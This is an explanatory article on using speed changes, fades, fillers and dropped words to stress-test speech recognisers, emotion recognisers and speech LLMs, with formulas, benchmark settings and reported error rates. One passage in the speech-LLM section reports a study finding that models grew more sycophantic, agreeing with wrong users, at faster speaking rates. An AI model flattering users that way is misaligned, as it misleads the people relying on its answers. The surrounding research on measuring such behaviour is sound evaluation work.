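# Speed changes, fades, fillers and dropped words as stress tests for speech models

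## What a signal distortion is and how it tests a speech model

A speech model is a program that takes recorded speech as input and produces something from it, such as a transcript, an estimate of the speaker's emotion or an answer to a spoken question. Developers mostly test these models on clean recordings, with or without added background noise. A signal distortion instead changes the speech itself by speeding up the voice, fading it, inserting an "um", or cutting out a word or a single sound. People hurry, hesitate and walk out of the room while talking to phones and smart speakers, and distortions imitate some of this under controlled conditions.

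Suppose someone tells a voice assistant, "Turn off the heating and lock the front door," and the request lasts three seconds. Played 1.25 times as fast, it lasts 2.4 seconds, and the voice also rises by about four semitones unless the software corrects for it. Speeding up only a one-second stretch, such as "lock the front", by the same factor saves a fifth of a second, and the speaker seems to rush and then recover. A fade makes "door" a little quieter than "turn". A filler gives "Turn off the heating and, um, lock the front door". Dropping the small words gives "Turn off heating lock front door", which most people would still understand. Dropping single sounds can give "Tuhn off the heatin' an' lock the fron' door", which is roughly how many English speakers say it anyway, but it can also remove the "h" and change "heating" to "eating".

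### Distortion against added noise

Additive noise follows the formula y = x + n, where x is the original speech, n is the noise and y is what the model receives. All of x is still present in y. A single number, the signal-to-noise ratio, describes how severe the noise is. It compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise in decibels, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

A distortion replaces x with some function of it, y = f(x), and the function differs from case to case:

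- A fade multiplies the speech by a slowly changing volume, y(t) = g(t)·x(t).
- A speed change reads through the recording at a different rate, y(t) = x(at), with a = 1.25 for the faster version above.
- Cutting out the stretch between times t₁ and t₂ leaves x(t) as it was up to t₁ and continues with x(t + t₂ − t₁), so that everything after the cut arrives early.
- A filler pushes the rest of the sentence later and puts another piece of audio in the gap.

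Some of these distortions are nearly reversible. Slowing a sped-up recording back down gives almost the original, whereas nothing in the audio can restore a dropped word. The signal-to-noise ratio is of little use for measuring the strength of these distortions. The difference between a slightly sped-up copy and the original is about as loud as the speech, even if a listener would barely notice the change. Each distortion therefore needs its own unit of strength, such as a speed factor or a percentage of loudness per second.

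The fullest set of distortions for emotional speech comes from *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2021), referred to below as the IEMOCAP distortion study. It applies them to IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by ten actors. It defines signal distortion as any modulation other than sound added in the background, which can come from how the speaker talks, the room, internet lag or the speaker's movement. Six of its nine categories concern time, loudness and missing or inserted speech.

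| Distortion | Setting in the IEMOCAP distortion study | Real condition it imitates | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-utterance speed | 1.25× or 0.75× | Hurried or slow speaker | Time (and pitch, with resampling) |
| Segment speed | One random stretch at 1.25× | Network lag, or a burst of hurried speech | Time, in one place |
| Fade | Loudness up or down by 2% a second | Speaker walking towards or away from the device | Level |
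| Filler | "Uh" or "umm" from the same speaker, with or without long pauses around it | Hesitation | Content and time |
| Dropped word | Random picks from "a", "the", "an", "so", "like", "and" | Casual, clipped speech | Content and time |
| Dropped sound | Five patterns, such as the "t" in "front door" | Casual pronunciation | Content within a word, and time |

Some of the real-world counterparts in the third column are better supported than others. Jaiswal and Mower Provost name a specific one only for the fade (a user moving away) and for dropped sounds, which linguists have documented in American English. The other pairings are plausible interpretations, and a uniform 1.25× speed-up is at best a rough approximation of hurried speech.

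Their remaining three categories are pitch shift, reverberation, and added laughter or crying. Researchers often group these with the six, though they don't fit neatly. Reverberation adds delayed, weaker copies of the speech to the original, and speech recognition benchmarks usually include it under room acoustics. An added sob is similar to ordinary additive noise, except that it conveys its own emotion.

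### From sound wave to output

A microphone turns air pressure into a string of numbers, commonly 16,000 a second for speech. For many models, a first step slices this string into short overlapping windows and measures how much energy each window holds at each frequency. These measurements, laid out in order, form a spectrogram, in which each window is one frame. Jaiswal and Mower Provost use the common choice of 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and summarise each window with 40 numbers, one per frequency band, with the bands spaced roughly as in human hearing. The three-second request becomes a grid of 298 frames by 40 bands.

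A neural network called the encoder converts this grid into a sequence of learned features, and a last component turns the features into the output. Some encoders skip the spectrogram. For example, wav2vec 2.0, which the IEMOCAP distortion study also tested, learns features from the raw wave.

Each distortion changes the grid. Playing the request at 1.25× shortens it from 298 frames to 238, so each speech sound occupies a fifth fewer frames, and resampling also moves the energy into higher bands. A fade dims the later frames. A cut joins two sounds that were not adjacent in the original speech, sometimes with an audible jump. A consonant lasting 50 milliseconds spans about five frames, so dropping it removes very little of the grid, even when it turns "heating" into "eating".

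### Three kinds of model and their scores

Speech recognisers turn speech into text. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, sort them into three generations. The oldest maps audio frames straight to characters without a language model, a component that estimates which words tend to follow others. The second, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, learns these patterns from its training transcripts. The newest feeds the encoder's output into a large language model already trained on text. When a distortion removes speech, a recogniser with a language model can fill the gap with likely words that nobody said.

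Speech models are usually scored by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. The heating request has nine words. If the recogniser returns "Turn off the eating and lock front door now", it has made one substitution ("eating"), one deletion (the second "the") and one insertion ("now"), so WER is 3/9, or 33%. Insertions can push WER above 100%. WER also gives every word the same weight, although here losing "the" does no harm, while mishearing "heating" as "eating" may leave the heating on. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example for assistants that act on what they transcribe, in which one inserted word turns "delete" into "delete all".

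**Emotion recognisers** predict the emotion that listeners would hear in a voice. Some choose among named emotions, while others, including those in the IEMOCAP distortion study, score the voice on activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive). At least two people rated each IEMOCAP utterance from 1 to 5, and Jaiswal and Mower Provost sorted the averages into low (up to 2.75), mid (up to 3.25) and high. The middle class is only half a point wide, so a small shift in what listeners hear can move an utterance from one class to another.

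The score here is unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of recordings the model classifies correctly in each class, averaged across classes. If a test has 20 low, 60 mid and 20 high recordings, and the model gets 10, 48 and 4 of them right, the shares are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20, and UAR is 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 62%, which makes the model look better than it is, since a program that always answered "mid" would score 60%. That program's UAR would be 0.33, the chance level for three classes.

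**Speech LLMs** are large language models that respond to speech. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a popular design in which a speech encoder feeds a small network, called a projector, that converts the speech features into the form the language model expects. Only the projector needs training. *VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these models, which reply in text, from end-to-end models, which also reply in speech. Tests usually score both types by the share of spoken questions they answer correctly.

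The three kinds increasingly overlap. Ginjala and colleagues' newest recognisers contain a language model, and *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) adapts a speech LLM to classify emotion. A test needs to specify which output it scores, because the same distortion can be harmless for one output and harmful for another.

### Perturb and compare

To test a speech model, testers run it on a recording whose right answer is known, distort the recording, run the model again and compare the results. They repeat this at several strengths because they can learn little from one setting about where a model starts to fail. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), for example, speeds recordings up by factors of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. Starting from a clean recording means that any change in the output comes from the distortion. A poor recording from the real world usually has several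 faults at once, and testers cannot tell from a wrong transcript which one caused the error.

Some tests give up part of that control for realism. *EVA-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated caller to evaluate voice agents, which carry out tasks in conversation. The caller may speak rapidly, leave long silences or correct themselves mid-sentence, and the test can add a poor phone connection with lost packets and fluctuating volume. The source of the speech also matters. Tay and colleagues alter only recordings of real people, arguing that synthetic voices lack natural hesitations and can make models look better than they are. VoxEval synthesises its questions, which makes it easy to produce thousands of them in matched versions.

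Benchmarks differ in how they compare results on clean and distorted speech. Speech Robust Bench subtracts the clean WER from the distorted WER. *VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou et al., 2025), which tests 22 speech LLMs on disfluent questions such as "What is the capital of, um, France?", reports accuracy relative to each model's own accuracy on fluent speech. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each recording in one dataset, the WER of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 32% to 59%, and that of a newer model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, from 4.7% to 33.9%. The newer model's WER rose slightly more in percentage points and far more in proportion, but it still made many fewer errors on the damaged speech. The WER on distorted speech is the most useful figure for choosing a recogniser for a bad phone line, while the absolute and relative changes are more useful for finding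 out what a distortion does to a model.

### When the right answer changes

All of this assumes that the distortion does not change the right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which set out a testing method for language models, calls the simple case an invariance test, where the input changes in a way that should not matter and the output should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the output should change in a known way. Neither test needs a labelled recording, because both compare the model's outputs with each other. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change still passes an invariance test. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about audio, reports both accuracy and consistency with the model's answer to the clean audio for each condition.

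For a recogniser, a speed change or a fade is an invariance test as long as people can still follow the speech. That limit is easy to exceed. *DeepCruiser* (2018), an early tool that altered the volume, speed and clearness of recordings, came with a warning that a large enough change makes the audio unrecognisable to people. For this reason, *ASTER* (2023), which adds stuttering to recordings and flags transcripts that drift too far from the original text, relies on people to confirm each failure. About 31% of its reports were false alarms. Liu and colleagues had people listen to a tenth of their disfluent questions before trusting the scores, and the listeners could nearly always understand the intended meaning.

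Distortions that cut speech out are harder to score. If "the" is missing twice from the heating request, a perfect transcript of the remaining seven words gets a WER of 22% against the original nine-word reference, while a recogniser that restores both words from its language statistics gets 0%. If the reference is shortened to match the audio, the literal transcript gets 0% and the one with the restored words gets 29%. Which reference is right depends on the use. Someone dictating a letter may want the missing words back, while an agent about to delete files should act only on the words in the audio. Tay and colleagues cut recordings off mid-sentence and shorten the reference transcript to match, so their scoring favours the literal transcript. When *AnchorPrompt* silences a whole recording, it counts a refusal as the correct response.

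The problem goes deeper in emotion recognition, because the labels themselves depend on perception. IEMOCAP's labels record the emotion listeners heard, not what the actor felt. If a slowed-down voice sounds sadder to listeners, then "sadder" is the right answer for the slowed recording, and a model that sticks to the old label is wrong. Jaiswal and Mower Provost therefore played original and distorted versions to listeners before testing any model. They call a distortion perception-retaining if listeners mostly heard the same emotion afterwards, as with a fade, and perception-altering if listeners often heard a different one, as with a change of speed across the whole utterance. They treat the original label as a fair standard for a model only when the distortion is perception-retaining.

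## Changing speed and tempo

A moderate change of pace can alter the emotion people hear in a recording but should not change its transcript. Testers alter the pace in two ways. Resampling shortens the speech and raises its pitch, as when someone plays a vinyl record too fast. Time-scale modification shortens the speech but keeps the pitch, as the 1.5× button in a podcast app does. Papers often call both "speed" changes, although the resulting audio is quite different.

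### Resampling

Five seconds of speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second contains 80,000 samples. To make it 1.25 times as fast, software reads the recording at positions 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and so on, estimates the values that fall between two stored samples, and saves the results as a new recording. The new recording has 64,000 samples and lasts four seconds when played at the same 16,000 samples a second. In the formula y(t) = x(at), x is the old recording, y is the new one, and a is 1.25, so the sound one second into the new recording comes from 1.25 seconds into the old one.

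The voice also rises in pitch because each vibration gets shorter. If a man's vocal folds vibrate once every 8 milliseconds, his pitch is 125 Hz. After the speed-up, the vibrations come every 6.4 milliseconds and the pitch is 156 Hz. A tone sin(2πft) becomes sin(2πfat), so every frequency f moves to af. An octave is a doubling of frequency and contains twelve semitones, so the pitch rises by 12·log₂(a) semitones, which is 3.9 for a = 1.25, 7.0 for a = 1.5 and a full octave for a = 2. Slowing to 0.75 stretches the five seconds to 6.7 and lowers the voice by 5.0 semitones.

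Resampling shifts every frequency, including the formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that listeners use to tell vowels apart. When people raise their pitch, their throats stay the same size and the formants move little. Resampling moves the formants by the full factor, which is why a sped-up voice sounds like a smaller person and, at 2×, like a cartoon character. Women's formants are very roughly 15 to 20% higher than men's, so a 25% speed-up raises a man's formants above those of a typical woman. It also shortens a spectrogram of about 500 frames to about 400 and moves a resonance at 1,000 Hz up roughly two of the 40 bands. A recogniser that fails on this input may have failed because of the timing, the shifted frequencies or both.

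Resampling also removes some treble. A recording at 16,000 samples a second can hold frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. A 1.25× speed-up would push everything above 6,400 Hz past that limit, so the software has to filter those frequencies out first, or they would fold back into the recording as false tones. Slowing to 0.75× leaves the band above 6,000 Hz empty. Much of the energy of an "s" is in these high frequencies, so part of the damage at strong settings may come from losing or shifting that energy.

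### Keeping the pitch with WSOLA

Time-scale modification has to shorten the speech without shortening the vibrations inside it. The classic method, waveform-similarity overlap-add (WSOLA), which Verhelst and Roelands published in 1993, does this by leaving small pieces out. For a 1.25× speed-up it could run like this:

1. Copy a 40-millisecond window from the start of the recording to the output, with the volume fading in over its first half and out over its second.
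2. Move 25 milliseconds along the original, to roughly where the next window should start.
3. Search a few milliseconds either side of that point for the window that looks most like the natural continuation of the last one, meaning the audio that followed it in the original.
4. Place that window in the output 20 milliseconds after the last one, so that its fade-in overlaps the earlier fade-out, and go back to step 2.

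Two hundred rounds use up the five seconds of input and produce four seconds of output. The pitch stays the same because the samples inside each window keep their spacing, so a vibration of 8 milliseconds is still 8 milliseconds long. The search in step 3 shifts each window until the vibrations in neighboring windows line up. Without it, the peaks of one window could land on the troughs of the next, and the two would partly cancel and give the voice a rough warble. In a steady vowel, the method in effect removes a whole vibration here and there, or repeats one when it slows speech down, which few listeners would notice.

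WSOLA works less well on sounds that don't repeat, such as the burst of a "t", which lasts a few milliseconds. A speed-up can skip part of the burst, and a slow-down can copy it twice, so that the "t" seems to stutter. *STSM-FiLM* (Wisnu, Zezario and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the classic methods smear sudden sounds and degrade at extreme speeds. Between half and double speed, though, the damage to clean speech seems modest. In a small listening test in the paper, 15 people rated English samples and 10 rated Mandarin ones, using four utterances at six speeds in that range. WSOLA averaged 4.12 out of 5 for English and 4.53 for Mandarin.

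Newer tools use neural networks, and the choice of tool affects results more than researchers tend to acknowledge. In the same study, listeners rated one neural system about as highly as WSOLA (4.21 and 4.58), while an older one, TSM-Net, scored below 2. At the same speeds, a recogniser's average WER was 10% on output from the best neural system, 44% on output from TSM-Net and over 100% on output from a version built on an audio-compression model. If a test reports only "1.5×", readers can't tell how much of the error came from the pace and how much from the software.

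### Speeding up one stretch

The IEMOCAP distortion study also includes a local version, which speeds up one randomly chosen stretch of the utterance to 1.25× and leaves the rest unchanged. The software then rejoins the pieces, preferably with a brief crossfade to prevent clicks. A two-second stretch of a five-second recording shrinks to 1.6 seconds, which shortens the whole recording to 4.6 seconds. With resampling, the voice also jumps up 3.9 semitones at the start of the stretch and drops back at the end, as if another speaker had cut in. WSOLA changes only the rhythm and keeps the pitch, so it imitates network lag better, because internet-call software often catches up after a delay by playing queued speech slightly fast at its normal pitch.

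Changing the speed of part of a sentence can alter which word people hear. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösi, Lim and colleagues (2026) played listeners sentences such as "I heard them say peel", where the last word could be mistaken for "pill". English speakers give "peel" a slightly longer vowel than "pill". Slowing the phrase between about 800 and 300 milliseconds before the final word made listeners more likely to hear "pill", since the vowel then seemed short by comparison. Slowing the speech from just before the word made them more likely to hear "peel". French speakers of English recognised an unaltered "peel" 76.8% of the time. They recognised it 98.4% of the time when the earlier context was fast and the word itself was slow, and 43.2% of the time when the context was slow and the word was fast.

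Native English listeners barely reacted to timing changes in clean audio. They started to rely on timing when the researchers added distortion, echo and crowd noise, or when the vowel was unclear. The strongest manipulations made the context up to 1.5 times as fast and the word up to twice as long. These changes are much larger than 1.25×, so a typical random stretch probably does little harm to the words, though it could do some, especially when the test combines it with noise.

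### What happens to recognition errors

*Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajendran and Zou, 2022) provided early evidence on how pretrained recognisers handle speed changes. It tested wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on resampled recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. WER was lowest near the original speed and rose in both directions. HuBERT was more robust, but the comparison wasn't quite even because it used a large HuBERT and a base-sized wav2vec 2.0.

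Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, tests these changes more finely. Its 114 scenarios, which also cover noise, echo and deliberate attacks, include speed, tempo and pitch as separate distortions, each at four levels in each direction. It changes tempo with the SoX audio program, whose tempo effect is a form of WSOLA. The table lists the settings, with pitch converted from octaves to semitones, and adds how much resampling raises the pitch at each faster setting.

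| Level | Faster (speed or tempo) | Slower (speed or tempo) | Pitch rise when resampling at the faster setting | Separate pitch shift, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25× | 0.875× | 3.9 semitones | 3 semitones |
| 2 | 1.5× | 0.75× | 7.0 semitones | 6 semitones |
| 3 | 1.75× | 0.625× | 9.7 semitones | 9 semitones |
| 4 | 2× | 0.5× | 12 semitones | 12 semitones |

Since the last two columns nearly match, the shifted frequencies are the likely cause if a recogniser fails at 1.5× speed but copes with 1.5× tempo. The six-semitone pitch shift provides a way to check this.

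To average over such different scenarios, Shah and colleagues needed a common scale. Averaged as it stands, the rise in WER treats ten extra points in deafening noise the same as ten extra points after a barely audible change. They therefore divide it by a difficulty score:

normalised WER degradation (NWERD) = (WER distorted − WER clean) / difficulty

The difficulty score combines the outputs of two programs that predict how listeners would rate sound quality. PESQ compares the distorted recording with the clean one, and DNSMOS, a neural network, uses only the distorted recording. Shah and colleagues rescale both outputs to a mean of 50. Errors count for more when the distorted speech still sounds good, so ten extra points of WER give an NWERD of 20% at difficulty 50 but 12.5% at difficulty 80.

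The idea is sensible, but it suits noise better than changes of speed. The PESQ part of the difficulty score is 85.7 for speech slowed to 0.875× and 86.1 for speech under white noise as loud as the voice, although the noisy speech is clearly harder to listen to. This is probably because PESQ requires the two recordings to be aligned in time, and a slowed copy drifts away from the original. DNSMOS gives 17.6 for the slowed speech and 117.3 for the noisy speech. Averaging the two measures gives the mild slowdown a difficulty of 50.7, so a recogniser's errors on it are penalised about a third as much as they would be under DNSMOS alone.

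Even with this discount, the benchmark found a large difference between two leading recognisers. NVIDIA's Canary-1b then ranked first on the public Open ASR Leaderboard, and Whisper large ranked tenth. On clean English speech, Canary had a lower WER than Whisper large, 6.0% against 8.0%. On the group of special effects that includes speed, tempo and pitch, its NWERD was 15.0%, against 2.8% for Whisper large. The group also contains effects such as chorus and boosted bass, but in Shah and colleagues' breakdown by effect, Canary is much more sensitive than Whisper to speed and pitch changes in particular.

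Shah and colleagues suspect that Whisper's training data included film soundtracks, music and other processed audio, since its developers used almost no artificial distortion in training. The training data can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper base was trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio but scored 22.5% on the same group, eight times Whisper large's score and worse than Canary's. The two Whisper models differ mainly in size (74 million parameters against 1.55 billion), and larger models tended to be more robust across the benchmark.

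A newer test found steep losses at one fairly ordinary setting. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded 3.9 hours of people discussing language-technology papers, then ran three recognisers on the recordings at normal speed and at 1.5×. WER rose in every case:

| Recogniser | Australian English | Indian English | Chinese English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (OpenAI's online service) | 18.2% → 26.0% | 9.6% → 14.8% | 15.0% → 20.8% |
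| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 8.6% → 20.8% | 9.0% → 16.2% | 8.6% → 23.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 25.6% | 4.1% → 17.1% | 4.4% → 22.2% |

CrisperWhisper, a Whisper variant built for word-for-word transcripts, made far fewer errors than the other two models at normal speed, but it lost that lead at 1.5×, where its errors rose four- or fivefold. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has learned to represent speech independently of its pace, and they recommend training on speech at varied tempos. For most combinations of model and accent, the speed-up also hurt accuracy more than added white noise did in a parallel test.

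Each accent is represented by one speaker, so the columns compare three individuals more than three accents. Jin and colleagues also made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and an editor who leaves plausible wording alone will favour the system that produced it. This may explain some of CrisperWhisper's lead at normal speed, and so some of its collapse when the speech is sped up. "Accelerate the speech to 1.5 times faster" could mean either resampling, which raises voices by seven semitones, or changing the tempo without changing the pitch. If the speech was resampled, the test is weaker evidence about people who talk fast than the conclusion suggests.

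In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller stretches, which most people would hardly notice, multiplying durations by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 without changing the pitch. They applied these stretches, as well as pitch shifts of up to two semitones, to 1,000 clips from sources such as courtrooms, medical consultations and air traffic control. They mainly studied hallucination, where a recogniser returns fluent text that nobody said. In one of their examples, a recogniser transcribed "ripped ocean jumper", recorded in a home, as "Thank you."

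In Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, stretching and pitch shifting raised both WER and the hallucination rate by roughly 242%, while white noise raised them by about 142%. The hallucination rate of wav2vec 2.0, which has no separate text-generating component, rose by 50%. These results are hard to reconcile with Speech Robust Bench, where much larger changes had very little effect on Whisper large. Part of the gap may arise because these are relative increases, and a 242% increase turns an error rate of 2% into 6.8%. The clips were also difficult before they were altered, whereas Speech Robust Bench used clean read speech and lecture recordings, and a small distortion can cause many more errors in a recording that the model already struggled to transcribe. The hallucination rates are also somewhat imprecise because Atwany and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the errors.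 It agreed with a human annotator on 60% of cases, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%. That much disagreement would not erase a tenfold difference in rates, but it might erase smaller differences between models.

### Speech LLMs at several speeds

A speech LLM can mishear a few words and still give the same answer, but speaking pace can affect more than word recognition. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user who is wrong, using speech at a base rate, a slower rate and a faster rate. Slower speech generally made models less inclined to over-agree and readier to accept a valid correction, while faster speech tended to do the opposite. The differences were statistically detectable but weak, and many individual conditions showed the reverse pattern. A model could therefore recognize every word of faster speech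 and still respond differently, which a test of transcripts alone would miss.

### How much speed people can take

Whether a recogniser's loss of accuracy at 1.5× speed should count as a failure depends partly on how well people understand sped-up speech. Listeners can follow heavily compressed speech, but intelligibility falls as the rate climbs towards about three times a normal conversational pace. Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, compressed sentences to roughly that pace, 15.6 syllables a second, and found that listeners understood more when 100 milliseconds of silence was inserted between the syllables.

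At 15.6 syllables a second, each syllable lasts 64 milliseconds. With the silence added, a new syllable arrives every 164 milliseconds, or 6.1 times a second, which is close to ordinary fast talking. The silences add no information about the words, so enough of each syllable must have survived the compression, and the listeners must have lacked the time to process it. A recogniser has no such time limit, but Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 both reduce the audio to one set of features for every 20 milliseconds, which leaves about three sets for a 64-millisecond syllable. Silences between syllables wouldn't obviously help with that, and they might well be unfamiliar to a model trained on normal speech.

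Studies of how people adapt to compressed speech give a sense of the workable range. *Speech Perception in Older Adults* used WSOLA to cut sentences to 45 to 50% of their original length, with milder compression for people with poorer hearing. *Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition* went down to 35%, a speed-up of nearly 2.9×, but the resulting rate was only 269 words a minute, so the original talker must have been speaking at about 94. A speed factor alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because 1.5× applied to a hurried speaker can produce faster speech than 2.5× applied to a slow one. Few speech recognition benchmarks report the rate in words or syllables.

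People also get better at understanding compressed speech within minutes. In the study of older adults, the researchers measured recognition of the first two compressed sentences, then tracked how fast it improved over the next eight. *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences* found that such quick gains last over time, and that people who adapt well to compressed speech also tend to do better with naturally fast speech and with speech in noise. However, the gains carry over poorly to material unlike what people practised on. A recogniser doesn't improve this way during an ordinary test, because its weights are fixed and it usually processes each recording separately. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to report whether the listeners had practised.

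Timing experiments from 2026 give reason to doubt that people and recognisers respond to pace in the same way. Tuttösi and colleagues synthesised sentences containing one or two words from confusable pairs such as "peel" and "pill", with no context to favour either word. One version ran at a conversational pace and another was slowed throughout to take 1.6 times as long. They tested 56 French speakers and Whisper.

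Slowing everything cut the French listeners' errors on words with long vowels like "peel" from 60.2% to 37.6% in sentences with one target word, but raised their errors on words with short vowels like "pill" from 16.9% to 29.7%, because a stretched "pill" starts to resemble "peel". Whisper's errors on the target words fell from 21.4% to 16.4%, its best result on any version. Stretching only the long-vowel words helped the listeners most but hardly helped Whisper. Slowing everything also raised the share of Whisper's errors that were words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel", from 28.6% at the conversational pace to 68.4%.

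A recogniser's score is a poor guide to which version of a sentence people will understand. *You Sound a Little Tense* (Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion about using Whisper to judge speech meant for second-language listeners. The listeners' own opinions can also mislead. They rated stretched short-vowel words as clearer than unstretched ones but got more of them wrong. Having listeners write down or pick out the words is therefore a better test of whether people can still follow distorted speech than asking them how clear it sounds.

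### Real hurry and artificial hurry

Testers usually speed up recordings to find out how a model will cope with people who talk fast. WSOLA at factor a shortens any sound of d milliseconds to about d/a, but people who talk fast shorten some sounds more than others. According to *Don't speak too fast!*, a study of children with a language impairment, speakers of English and French shorten vowels more than consonants, and English speakers shorten unstressed syllables more than stressed ones. In natural fast speech, neighbouring sounds also overlap and blend, and some disappear.

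In the first section's request, "Turn off the heating and lock the front door", 1.25× compression would shorten a 200-millisecond "and" to 160 milliseconds and keep all three of its sounds. A person in a hurry might say "heating 'n' lock", dropping the vowel and the "d" but keeping the stressed first syllable of "heating" at almost its usual length. Resampling is even less like hurried speech, because it also changes the voice as if the speaker's throat had shrunk.

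People find naturally fast speech harder to understand than normal speech that a computer has compressed to the same overall rate. *Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition* makes this point when explaining its choice of material, and *Economy of Effort or Maximum Rate of Information?* describes two earlier experiments that support it. In one, on Dutch sentences, listeners responded more slowly to a speaker who had talked fast than to a compressed recording of normal speech. In the other, listeners recognised far fewer words in natural fast speech than in compressed speech. The proposed explanation is that compressed speech still contains every sound the speaker carefully made, and listeners can take the sounds in quickly enough. A person talking fast is limited by how quickly the tongue and lips can move, so they cut the movements short and produce a poorer signal.

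If that holds for recognisers, a compression test makes fast speech look easier than it is. There are signs both for and against this. Jin and colleagues classified the errors a small Whisper model made on their recordings. The largest group involved function words such as "a" and "the", many of which were missing from the transcript. Hurried speakers shorten these weak, unstressed words most, while compression at least leaves them in the audio.

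Natural differences in pace, by contrast, seem to reduce recognisers' accuracy rather little. *Voice of India* (2026) grouped real-world recordings by speaking rate and found the same U shape as Rajendran and Zou. For Indic Conformer, a recogniser for Indian languages, WER was 27.57% on slow speech, 24.75% at moderate rates and 27.53% on very fast speech. The increase is under three points in either direction, against 5 to 20 points for the 1.5× speed-up in PAREDA. The comparison is loose, since the languages and models differ and speakers choose their own pace. Slow speakers may be hesitating, and fast speakers may be more fluent. But the comparison fits the idea that recognisers are trained on plenty of naturally fast speech and very little speech sped up to 1.5×, so they can fail on the artificial version because it is unfamiliar, even when no sounds are missing.

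Two recordings with the same average speed-up can differ in difficulty for a recogniser, depending on which parts were sped up most. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) tested AIxSpeed, which varies the speed within a recording and uses a recogniser to decide how fast each part can go. It sped up audiobook speech by 1.30× on average and a collection of learners' English by 1.29×. In both cases a wav2vec 2.0 model made fewer errors than on speech compressed evenly to the same average, and on the learners' speech it made fewer than at normal speed. The same model was used to choose the speeds and to score the result, so the gain probably overstates the benefit, and the paper cautions that it doesn't establish that people would understand the speech better. A closer imitation of hurried speech would need a separate speed factor for each sound, based on measurements of people talking fast. None of these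 studies tested one recogniser on natural and compressed speech at the same rate, which would show how much uniform compression misrepresents natural fast speech.

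## Fading and changing loudness

Loudness is simpler to alter than pace, because every sound keeps its timing and pitch. In the first section's formula for a fade, y(t) = g(t)·x(t), g is the gain, and g = 1 leaves the speech unchanged. In decibels the gain is 20·log₁₀(g), so halving every sample lowers the level by about 6 dB and multiplying every sample by ten raises it by 20 dB.

With a constant gain, g is one number for the whole recording. In a fade out g falls as the recording goes on, and in a fade in it rises. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.transforms._transforms*, part of a widely used audio toolkit, the fade function takes g to zero and offers five curves for getting there. Halfway through a fade out, the speech is 2.2 dB quieter on the logarithmic curve, 6 dB quieter on the linear one and 9 dB quieter on the exponential one. A tester who reports only that the audio "fades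 out" therefore leaves out how much quieter the speech is at each point.

Clipping happens when a gain pushes samples past the largest value the file can hold, usually written as 1. With a gain of g = 10, a sample of 0.05 becomes 0.5, but a sample of 0.3 would become 3, so the file stores 1 instead. This flattens the peaks of the wave and adds frequencies that the speaker never produced, which listeners hear as harshness. Dividing by g recovers the samples that didn't clip, but not those that did, because samples of 0.3 and 0.8 have both become 1.

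### What a gain does to a spectrogram

Multiplying the waveform by a gain g multiplies the power P in every frequency band by g². Most front ends, the processing steps between the recording and the model's first learned layer, then take logarithms. Since log₁₀(g²P) = log₁₀(P) + 2·log₁₀(g), a constant gain adds the same amount to every cell of the spectrogram. A fade adds an amount that changes from frame to frame, but it barely affects the pattern within each frame. At 2% a second, the gain changes by only 0.05% during a 25-millisecond window.

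Many front ends also normalise the level, for instance by subtracting each band's average over the utterance. If c(m) is the offset in frame m and c̄ is its average, the subtraction leaves c(m) − c̄, which is zero for a constant gain. A fade that lowers the level steadily by 12 dB has an average offset of −6 dB, so the first frame ends up 6 dB too high and the last 6 dB too low.

The recogniser wav2vec 2.0 normalises the raw wave by subtracting the recording's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A constant gain scales the wave, its mean and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels exactly. A fade doesn't cancel, because its gain changes over time while the whole recording is divided by the same number.

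Whisper also rescales its input but does not subtract the recording's own average, so a constant gain remains as an offset that the model has to learn to ignore. According to Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the code, Whisper raises any value more than 80 dB below the loudest one up to that level, then adds 4 and divides by 4. Ten times the amplitude therefore raises the input values by 0.5, on a scale that spans 2 from the lowest possible value to the peak.

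The copy of the code on Hugging Face first applies another floor, raising any power below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value. If a recording's highest power is below 10⁻², this fixed floor narrows the 80 dB range, and the softest sounds are lost first.

| Change | After wav2vec 2.0's normalisation | After Whisper's rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | Gone | A uniform offset |
| Fade in or out | The drift remains | The drift remains |
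| Clipping | Flattened waves remain | Flattened waves remain, with an offset |

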